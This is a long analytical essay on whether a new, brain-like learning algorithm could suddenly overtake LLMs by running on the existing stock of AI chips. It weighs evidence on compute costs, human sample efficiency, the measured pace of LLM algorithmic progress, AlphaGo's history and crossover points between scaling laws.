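A larger training run would directly make the new paradigm's first AI more capable. Greenblatt estimates that in Go, every tenfold increase in compute moved DeepMind's self-taught programs up by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. For AI that matches top human experts, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, 300 times more compute would add about three standard deviations, and 25,000 times more would add about five. Greenblatt counts a Go program as strongly superhuman if it is three standard deviations above the best human. So if Byrnes is right about how much compute training would take, developers could reach that level without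 any new chips.

These figures assume that the larger model has enough to learn from and that the algorithm works well at that size, and neither is certain. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some observers suspect that xAI had missed algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

The simplest way to use existing chips is to run more copies of the new AI, because its developers have already paid for the training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If each of those could run one AI at human speed, together they could run 16 million AI workers. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions.

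But those chips are already in use. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus 2. That is no more than $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, or about $6 an hour. At this price, one training run of the size Byrnes expects would cost about $80,000, even with the chips running at 40% of full speed. Running a million copies for a year, with one H100 each, would cost $50 billion, about what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

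A small group could therefore train the new AI but could not afford to run a million copies of it. The group would first need investors or customers, and rents would rise as it rented more chips. If each copy did an hour of skilled work for $6, the group could soon outbid most current users of the chips, but negotiating contracts and moving to new machines would still take time.

A large AI company would have a much easier start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it used about half of its computing that year for research and training. It could have moved about 850,000 H100-equivalents to a new paradigm without taking any away from serving customers.

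Many copies would also run into the problem that Shulman and Sandberg saw in human research. If 10,000 people cannot do ten years of work in one, neither can 10,000 copies that think at human speed. Running each copy faster would help more. At 100 times human speed, a year of thinking takes less than four days. But this works only if developers can split one AI's work across many chips and the chips can exchange results quickly enough. FLOP counts are a poor guide to whether they can. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The difference comes from things such as memory and the connections between chips, and a new algorithm might make quite different demands on both.

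Researchers would probably run experiments before any of this. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says that AI companies need many smaller experiments to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and expensive training run. If training runs were as small as Byrnes expects, a company could test thousands of variants at once. But if each run took two weeks, the company could do only 26 rounds a year in which it used the results of one round to plan the next, however much surplus hardware it had.

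### How the building boom changes the overhang

In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. By May 2026 the record was 760,000, and Epoch AI expects 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Moving a new algorithm from ten H100s to the largest data centre would have given it 10,000 times as much computing power in 2024, and could give it 370,000 times as much in 2028.

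The boom does not necessarily increase the challenger's lead over LLMs, because LLMs run on the same chips. If both have equal budgets and the challenger's compute-equivalent gain is constant, its lead is the same however large the budgets are. More chips do increase how capable the challenger could be at its debut and how many copies of it developers could run.

It is uncertain how long the boom will last. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could not keep quadrupling their computing power for long without dramatic changes in the economy. If LLMs disappointed investors, construction would slow, but the existing chips would remain and become cheaper to rent. Anyone who found a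 new algorithm soon afterwards could run it on a large surplus of these chips.

Sandberg noted in 2010 that slower growth in hardware would make a late breakthrough less sudden, but wondered who would want to slow down Moore's law. Limiting the stock of AI chips would be more practical today, since five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Such a limit would do more to restrict the number of copies of an AI than to stop anyone from training it. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7% as many as Colossus 2 has, but if Byrnes is right, the data centre could still train about 5,000 brain-like AIs a month.

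## Is there evidence that a far more efficient learning algorithm exists?

Surplus chips can produce a leapfrog only if there is an algorithm that makes much better use of them. Nobody has one yet, so the main evidence is the human brain, which learns a huge range of skills from little data and on little power. Byrnes calls it an existence proof. But people use the brain to support three different claims:

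1. A much more efficient learning algorithm is possible.
2. The algorithm is simple enough for a small group of researchers to work out.
3. Somebody can find it before LLMs reach the same ability.

The sudden takeoff that Byrnes expects needs all three to be true.

### What the brain is evidence for

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a person's brain uses about 0.6 cents of electricity in a 90-minute test session. This shows that efficient learning is physically possible, but the efficiency may come from neurons needing less energy than chips rather than from a better algorithm. Comparing the number of operations would be a fairer test of the algorithm. The estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a human lifetime is about 1/1,700 of the compute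 used to train Grok 4, but researchers disagree about how many operations to count for each neuron.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The largest LLMs take up terabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have passed down anything like a trained LLM, and most of what adults know must come from learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings and goals for the learning process. The genome's small size is only weak evidence that the learning algorithm is simple, since 750 megabytes can hold the text of several hundred long books.

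Better evidence for simplicity comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Foom & Doom 1* describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less uniform and starts out random, and that one learning algorithm trains all of it. If the same circuit can learn to see, talk and move a hand, researchers have only one algorithm to find. But how uniform the brain is remains debatable, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) stresses its "astounding cellular diversity and networked complexity".

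Byrnes also points out that humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with one unmodified brain design. None of these had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah, so evolution cannot have built in a separate ability for each. This is strong evidence that a single general learner is possible, but weaker evidence that such a learner would be fast on its own. People with much the same brains lived without farming for most of human history, and nobody builds a rocket without knowledge that others worked out first.

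### 200 million words against trillions

A learner's data is easier to count than its computation. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading LLMs on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times as much language as a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

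Patel doubts that LLMs have become much better at learning from each example. He thinks developers have improved them mainly by supplying more and better data, and by using more computing power to produce it. He sees reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, as a way of making data. The developer has a model attempt a problem many times, uses an automatic check to pick out the correct attempts, and trains the model to produce more like them. A model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student may do a textbook exercise once or twice.

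This works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. To get it that far, companies pay experts to write examples and marking guides. Patel says this takes at least hundreds of experts for each skill. A skill can be as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files.

Patel also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He infers that data matters more than training tricks, because rivals can collect data by putting questions to a leading model but cannot copy its developer's tricks that way. This is plausible but not conclusive, because tricks can also spread when engineers publish papers or change jobs. The compute needed for a given LLM ability may fall tenfold a year, but that estimate combines the gains from better data and better algorithms, so it doesn't show how much comes from each.

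### Is the comparison fair?

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave. A critic who debated Byrnes online in June 2026 argued that most of the apparent gap in learning efficiency comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks.

People get much worse when their experience stops helping. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player has to take a key to a door, described in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They changed how the game looked but not what the player had to do, and had a different group play each version.

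| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn as something misleading | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. But even without the cues, people needed far fewer actions than software in the one direct comparison, which used a smaller game. They needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while a learning program needed about 4 million either way. Losing the cues cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Some of the remaining advantage also came from experience, because players still knew that things fall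 and that the left arrow key means left.

Another way to test the objection is to give a machine some of what people already know. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that started with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It worked out the rules of each new game by testing possible explanations against what happened. On 79 of 90 simple video games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, and it often did better than they did. A standard deep-learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games.

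So known methods can learn quickly if they start with the right knowledge. But the researchers supplied that knowledge by hand. Their program received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described the rules in the same language the games were written in. A person has to learn most of this from experience, and the experiment doesn't show how a machine could do the same.

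Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with all the data that the self-driving company Waymo has used. But he argues that no known algorithm could learn from 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then practise in a real car for 30 hours and drive as well as a person. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. A critic conceded that some ideas are still missing, but thought that a much larger version of an existing method might reach that level with about two years of driving experience. Such a model would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a Tesla.

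### What if both get the same data?

Words are only part of what a child takes in. The critic estimated that the eyes send about 300 terabytes of data to the brain by age 12, compared with 80 terabytes of text for a large LLM. Byrnes and Patel reply that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else, so most of this extra data cannot be essential. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

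Existing methods also do poorly when trained on a child's data. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Frank and Yamins, 2026) reports that earlier vision systems trained on what infants and children see fell far short of human ability and did much worse than similar systems trained on curated image collections. The paper proposes a different kind of model as a way to learn from as little data as children do.

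Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, made a similar comparison for language. He analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. He also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. In his model of vocabulary growth,

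odds that a child says a given word ∝ (age)^κ

If κ is 1, each hour of listening helps as much as the last. Frank found values between 10.6 and 13.3 for children, and about 1 on a comparable measure for the language models. At 10.6, the odds rise about 1,500-fold each time a child's age doubles, compared with twofold if κ is 1. Older children learn more from the same amount of speech, perhaps because their memory improves and they can use words they know to work out new ones. The language models were small and used a design from 2019, but their lack of acceleration suggests that the gap is not just due to what children hear.

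LLMs train on far more data than people do, but they can now learn some new tasks as fast. Patel argued in June 2026 that prior learning could not explain the whole gap, because an educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language. The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September weakened that argument. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July and Astra scored 99.95% in September. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

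ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency. Its games, unlike most jobs, have fixed rules and clear goals, and Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it played any of them. But an LLM that has already learned a great deal can evidently learn a new game from very little experience.

### Saving data can cost computing

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel puts the leading LLMs at roughly 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Larger networks need less data, so perhaps the brain is just a very large network. To test this idea, Patel uses a formula that DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts an LLM's error from its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

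error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the error that no amount of training can remove. An infinitely large network would remove only the middle term. If the developer had split its computing optimally between N and D, the infinite network could reach the same error with (1 + b/a)^(1/b) times less data. DeepMind's values of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b make that about 8.5 times less, which is close to Patel's figure of roughly ten. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

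The formula measures only how well a model predicts text, which LLMs already do better than people. A much larger network might predict text only slightly better and still learn new skills from far fewer examples. So the calculation is good evidence that size alone will not close the gap in text prediction, but it doesn't rule out that size would help a lot with other abilities.

Better training methods also reduce the amount of data needed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 200 million tokens, coincidentally the same as Patel's figure for a human childhood. They repeated the data, used much stronger safeguards against memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimate that with unlimited computing, these methods would match the usual approach using about a fifth of the data. That fivefold improvement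 is large, but far smaller than a gap of 100,000-fold or more.

These methods save data by using more compute, and a brain-like algorithm might do the same. If it had to go over each experience thousands of times, it could learn from a childhood's worth of data and still need a large data centre. To leapfrog on existing chips, a new paradigm must save compute, so the gap in data is only indirect evidence that it could. Byrnes largely accepts this, and says sample efficiency is not the main reason for his low estimate of training compute.

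### A simple algorithm could still be hard to find

After decades of studying the cortex, researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do. *Foom & Doom 1* calls the simulations built on these theories unimpressive toy models. Byrnes takes this as a sign that something important is still undiscovered. But it also suggests that the discovery is difficult, as does the fact that evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to arrive at the brain.

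Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He also gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, which he says might have an elegant proof that nobody had found. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, the year after he wrote. A long record of failure evidently doesn't show whether success is near or far off.

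LLMs do not have to learn efficiently to be useful. It would be impractical for a person to read all the public code on the internet before writing a program, but Patel notes that an LLM can learn that way at a profit, because its developer pays for the training once and uses the result in billions of conversations. LLMs might therefore match people at most work while learning far less efficiently. If a better algorithm arrived after that, it would make AI cheaper to train, but its first version might be no more capable than the LLMs of the day. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never match people at most work, so in his view a better algorithm could surpass them whenever it arrived.

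Someone can accept the existence proof and still think a leapfrog unlikely. Suppose they are 95% sure that a much better algorithm is possible, see a 50% chance that it is simple if it is possible, and see a 30% chance that it will be found in time if it is simple. The chance of all three is then about 14%.

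## How much work separates a first working version from a mature one?

Even if somebody finds a much better algorithm, the first working version will probably be crude. Developers have been refining transformer-based LLMs since about 2018, and a new algorithm has to make up for that work. How far behind it starts depends partly on how much the work improved LLMs.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes two schools of thought. One, which he associates with Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get about as efficient as their data and hardware allow. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's hardware, data and other software, could plausibly have come close to 2017's best machine learning in three years, which is 60 person-years of work. The other school expects a long series of improvements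 that take thousands of person-years to find and together make a method many times more efficient.

LLMs are the obvious test case, but researchers disagree about how much more efficient LLMs have become.

### The high estimates

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied hundreds of language models and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, and 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. He wrote that leading AI companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and very occasionally tenfold.

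MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. Its overall forecast for the next year is about 20-fold catch-up progress, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Catch-up progress is the reduction in the compute needed to match a capability level that somebody has already reached.

A common way to make such estimates is to pick a level of performance and plot the training compute of the models that reached it against their release dates. Few developers publish their training compute, so one odd pair of models can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement.

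Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is now that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, but he finds that rate hard to reconcile with what developers changed. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms do not look that different.

### Taking the improvements out again

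Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements directly with an ablation experiment. They took a small modern transformer, swapped individual parts or training methods for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

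The gains also overlapped. A transformer with all the tested improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. Both figures include the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, so the later refinements alone cut compute by a factor of less than 7.9. Byrnes's explanation is that the old and new designs each had parts that worked well together, so putting one old part into a new design does more harm than its share of the total gain would suggest. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore overestimate how far a first version lags behind a mature one.

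In the revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of it came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. A 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between network size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and the other changes the researchers counted contributed a factor of 2.6. The transformer was a new design, so only the other two gains, about tenfold in total, resemble the refinements that a first version would lack.

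These experiments used networks with at most 29 million parameters. Ho worries that networks this small may not show how the gains behave at the scale of real LLMs. The experiments also covered changes only up to 2023 and did not test better data. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the team had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that one newer training method, Muon, gives about a twofold gain by itself.

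Two analyses from 2026 cover later years. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest of both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so here too the improvements overlapped.

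*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible, on eight H100s and always with the same data. In less than two years, contestants had made training roughly 30 times more efficient. Gundlach spreads that gain over seven years, because the contest started from a design much like that of 2019, and gets about 1.6-fold a year. People can evidently make up years of refinement quickly when they have a small model, a fixed goal and plenty of published ideas to try, though some of the contestants' tricks probably work only at that size.

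| Estimate | Gain per year | Total if it lasted seven years |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 20-fold | 1.3 billion-fold |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1,400-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 180-fold |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6-fold | 28-fold |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 24-fold |

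The last column is only arithmetic, since the higher figures describe recent progress that nobody claims has lasted that long. The estimates also cover different things. Patel and Han left out data written by experts or by AI, and the training that follows the initial learning from text. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

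### What did developers improve?

Byrnes sorts the changes to LLMs into five groups. He calls his estimates a quick attempt by someone with no experience of training LLMs. He raised the first estimate from 3–5-fold to tenfold after readers criticised it.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Better training methods; networks that use only some of their parts for each word | About tenfold since 2018, on top of the transformer |
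| Longer inputs | Ways to use less memory when reading long texts | Probably very important, size unknown |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Less precise arithmetic; better division of work between chips | Perhaps 20-fold over a hasty first attempt, or threefold many months later |
| Data | Filtering, expert-written examples, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| Changes that are not about efficiency | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measured |

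He thinks hardware optimisation takes constant work but cannot keep producing exponential gains, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. This work may also explain part of Amodei's high figure. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers then raise it back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement. Anyone who counts that as better software and also counts all the new chips as extra compute has counted the same gain twice.

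Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, at a cost of about $73. The cost of training a model of that quality had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 each year.

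Byrnes suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is well below Amodei's rate and somewhat below the rate Ho and colleagues found in 2024. But Byrnes chose the four numbers because they seemed plausible and gave the right product, so they show only that his account could be true. Gundlach did a similar calculation for an earlier $672 copy of GPT-2 and attributes about tenfold to hardware, threefold to data and how developers used it, and a little over twofold to everything else.

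Training time was still falling in 2026. Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy’s Autoresearch*, reports that it dropped from three hours to two within about a month, and METR (2026) mentions that AI agents found speedups to nanochat.

### Is Byrnes leaving too much out?

One commenter argued that human feedback and reasoning training count as efficiency gains, because a small model with them can match a larger one without them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to ten times more compute in the initial training. Byrnes answers that these changes matter but are not what Ho's 2024 study or Amodei was describing. Whether or not they count as efficiency gains, a new kind of AI that cannot yet follow instructions or use tools will do badly on many of the tasks people give LLMs, however efficient its core algorithm is.

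The same commenter objected to treating AI-written training data as separate from algorithms, because developers need a good algorithm to produce it. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games, yet most people would call it an advance in algorithms.

Another commenter pointed to Gopher, a model that DeepMind announced in 2021. Gopher used about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023, but matched them on a test of common sense. DeepMind had published no obvious trick to explain this, and the commenter took it as a sign that leading companies have valuable know-how hidden from outsiders. Byrnes suspects better data, because DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Lacking either would be a problem for a small group with a new method, although data is easier to buy than know-how.

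Ho's essay remains the best recent defence of fast progress. He compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released about five years later. The newer model used about the same training compute and scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. He also notes that LLMs improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so the progress can't come only from old improvements that help more at larger scales. He attributes much of it to better data, including data produced by other models. Some of that gain comes from the compute used to train those other models, which researchers usually leave out when they count the compute behind a distilled model.

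The evidence suggests that the core algorithm has improved modestly since the first transformer-based LLMs, perhaps about tenfold, and that everything else has improved much more, though that larger improvement is poorly measured.

### How quickly could a challenger mature?

Byrnes thinks the history of LLMs somewhat supports the view that people get close to the limit quickly. He expects a brain-like AI to need even less catching up, because it would not get its abilities from huge training datasets and would be cheap to train, so researchers could test changes quickly. This is part of why he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from clearly relevant to superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027* expects LLMs to need millions.

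His own figures for LLMs still imply a large gap between a crude version and a mature one. If the core algorithm improved tenfold, and good engineering is worth 20-fold over a hasty first attempt, the total is 200-fold. Greenblatt expects an early version to be about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. That is not a big difference, given how rough both numbers are. The two disagree much more about how long it would take to close the gap. A 1,000-fold improvement takes between six and seven years at 2.8-fold a year, but nearly 15 at 1.6-fold.

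LLM research may be a poor guide to the pace, because its experiments need so much compute. Developers didn't correct the rule for dividing compute until 2022, though it had been wrong since 2020. Byrnes suggests that this took so long partly because finding the mistake required a series of very large training runs. An algorithm that starts out efficient is easier to improve. If researchers could train a brain-like AI on ten H100s, they might find a similar mistake in weeks. But if Greenblatt is right about the first version, each full-scale experiment would need a large cluster, and progress would be slow for the same reason as with LLMs.

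Byrnes also expects help from neuroscience. Once researchers understood in outline how the brain learns, they could look up the details in perhaps 100,000 existing papers whenever they got stuck. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely. In his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that a 30-page guide could explain the simple core of modern LLMs, yet it took many years of research to reach them. The brain looks much more complicated to him. Byrnes replied that it is easy to overstate the brain's complexity.

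Another commenter imagined that the brain relies on 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Researchers who had found only a few might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take a long time, which would be the kind of bottleneck Byrnes says he cannot think of. Byrnes had already argued that an AI missing essential parts would not yet do anything LLMs cannot. That answers the objection only if most of the 20 are essential. If several only reduce the compute needed for learning, a company with enough chips could do without them for a while.

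The two also disagree about whether an early brain-like AI should imitate people. Greenblatt expects developers to give it a lot of human data to imitate, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP worth of training, because that would make it useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would get in the way of learning, because people who hear something they don't understand usually ask what it means, and they would learn less if they automatically repeated it instead. Greenblatt replies that LLMs do more than repeat. For instance, training on random computer code makes them better in many other contexts.

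### What the history of Go can show

Computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the level of the best players in Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and about 49 years in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). This is good evidence that human ability covers a wide range and that AI does not necessarily cross it quickly. But we can't infer much from it about how long one method takes to mature, because computers became vastly faster during those decades, and the Go programs that finally beat the best players used a different method from those that had played like beginners.

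AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to champion-level play in a single training run. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned only from games against itself. After 36 hours it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

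Byrnes uses this as an analogy for brain-like AI, which he expects to need very little extra research once it reaches human level. The training curve shows that a self-taught program doesn't have to slow down at human level. But DeepMind had finished designing the algorithm before the 72 hours of training began, so the curve can't show how much research the program needed.

Some of that earlier research was valuable. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with the older design and found two changes that each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. By Greenblatt's reading of the training curve, the 25-hour climb past the best human players was 1,600 points, so the two changes together added about three-quarters as much.

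The successive versions of AlphaGo are better evidence about the pace of research:

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Chips used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

The dates mark the first two versions' famous matches, Master's online games against top professionals, and the paper on Zero. In ten months, DeepMind gained more than 1,100 points while cutting from 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to 4. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the savings partly to better hardware and, more recently, to better algorithms.

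The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors. Even if all of them had worked on it full time for the two years from October 2015, the total would be 34 person-years, close to the top of Byrnes's range. Others at DeepMind probably helped, and the project used ideas from elsewhere. But his estimate looks less strange next to this figure than next to the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. Feedback comes much faster in Go than in most human work, though, so similar research on a general AI could take longer.

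The Go programs give some support to both sides of the argument about imitation. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to copy human experts. It played better than the self-taught version at first, but was overtaken within 24 hours. Master, which used the same basic algorithm as Zero but also learned from human games, had already beaten top professionals 60–0. So copying people produced a useful program sooner, as Greenblatt would expect, and did not stop a later version from becoming superhuman. But it was not necessary, because the best program learned without it.

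Byrnes once compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this analogy, LLMs would be doing a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrived. The new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people, whereas Byrnes expects a small, cheap project.

Greenblatt estimates that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled (two standard deviations above the median player) to strongly superhuman (7.5 standard deviations above), assuming its developers adapt it properly to each compute budget. How long it would take to scale up a new AI that much depends on how much compute the skilled version already uses. If it used ten H100s, a developer could get 300 times as many by renting 3,000. If it already needed one of the largest training runs in the world, and budgets kept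 growing 4.1-fold a year, a 300-fold increase would take about four years without better algorithms.

Results from Go may also understate how much compute the improvement takes. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 1.2 standard deviations, as Greenblatt expects for AI that matches top experts, improving by the full 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times more compute. A developer who started with ten H100s would then need nearly 400,000, about a third of the capacity projected for Colossus 2. A developer who started with as much compute as the largest training runs use would have to wait more than seven years for enough compute.

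## What if the new method's advantage grows with scale?

If a new method becomes more efficient relative to LLMs as compute grows, it could look poor on a university's computers and still be far better than LLMs in the largest data centres.

Researchers use a scaling law to describe how a method responds to compute. Part of a language model's error in predicting text is irreducible, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The rest, called the reducible error, falls as a power of the training compute C:

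reducible error = A ÷ C^α

The constant A sets the overall level of error, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. Ten times more compute cuts the reducible error by 11% if α is 0.05 and by 21% if α is 0.10. When two methods have different exponents, their curves meet at a crossover point.

### Losing every small test

As an example with invented figures, suppose a challenger has an exponent of 0.10 and the incumbent 0.05. Researchers first compare them at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 40 minutes' work for one H100 chip, and the challenger has twice the incumbent's reducible error. As compute grows, the challenger's error shrinks faster, and the ratio between the two errors is

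challenger's error ÷ incumbent's error = 2 ÷ (C ÷ 10¹⁸)^0.05

The curves cross when this ratio is 1, so (C ÷ 10¹⁸)^0.05 has to equal 2. Raising both sides to the power of 20 gives C ÷ 10¹⁸ = 2²⁰, or about a million. The crossover point is therefore about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose the incumbent trains with 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the crossover compute. Its error is 1,000^0.05 times lower than at the crossover. The challenger's exponent is twice as large, so it gets the same reduction with only √1,000, or about 32, times the crossover compute. That is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1/32 of what the incumbent used.

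| Training compute | Incumbent's error | Challenger's error | Compute the challenger needs to match the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 times more |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.71 | 1.00 | 32 times more |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.50 | 0.50 | The same |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.35 | 0.25 | 32 times less |

The incumbent would need 10³⁰ FLOP to match what the challenger achieves with 10²⁷, which makes the advantage look even bigger, at 1,000 times. Both ratios describe the same two curves, so a claim that one method is "32 times more efficient" means little without a stated level of compute or performance.

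At $6 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $4,000 and one of 10²⁴ about $4 million. A research group with a few thousand dollars per experiment would find that the new method performed worse every time. It might notice the gap narrowing, but only if it compared runs of several sizes.

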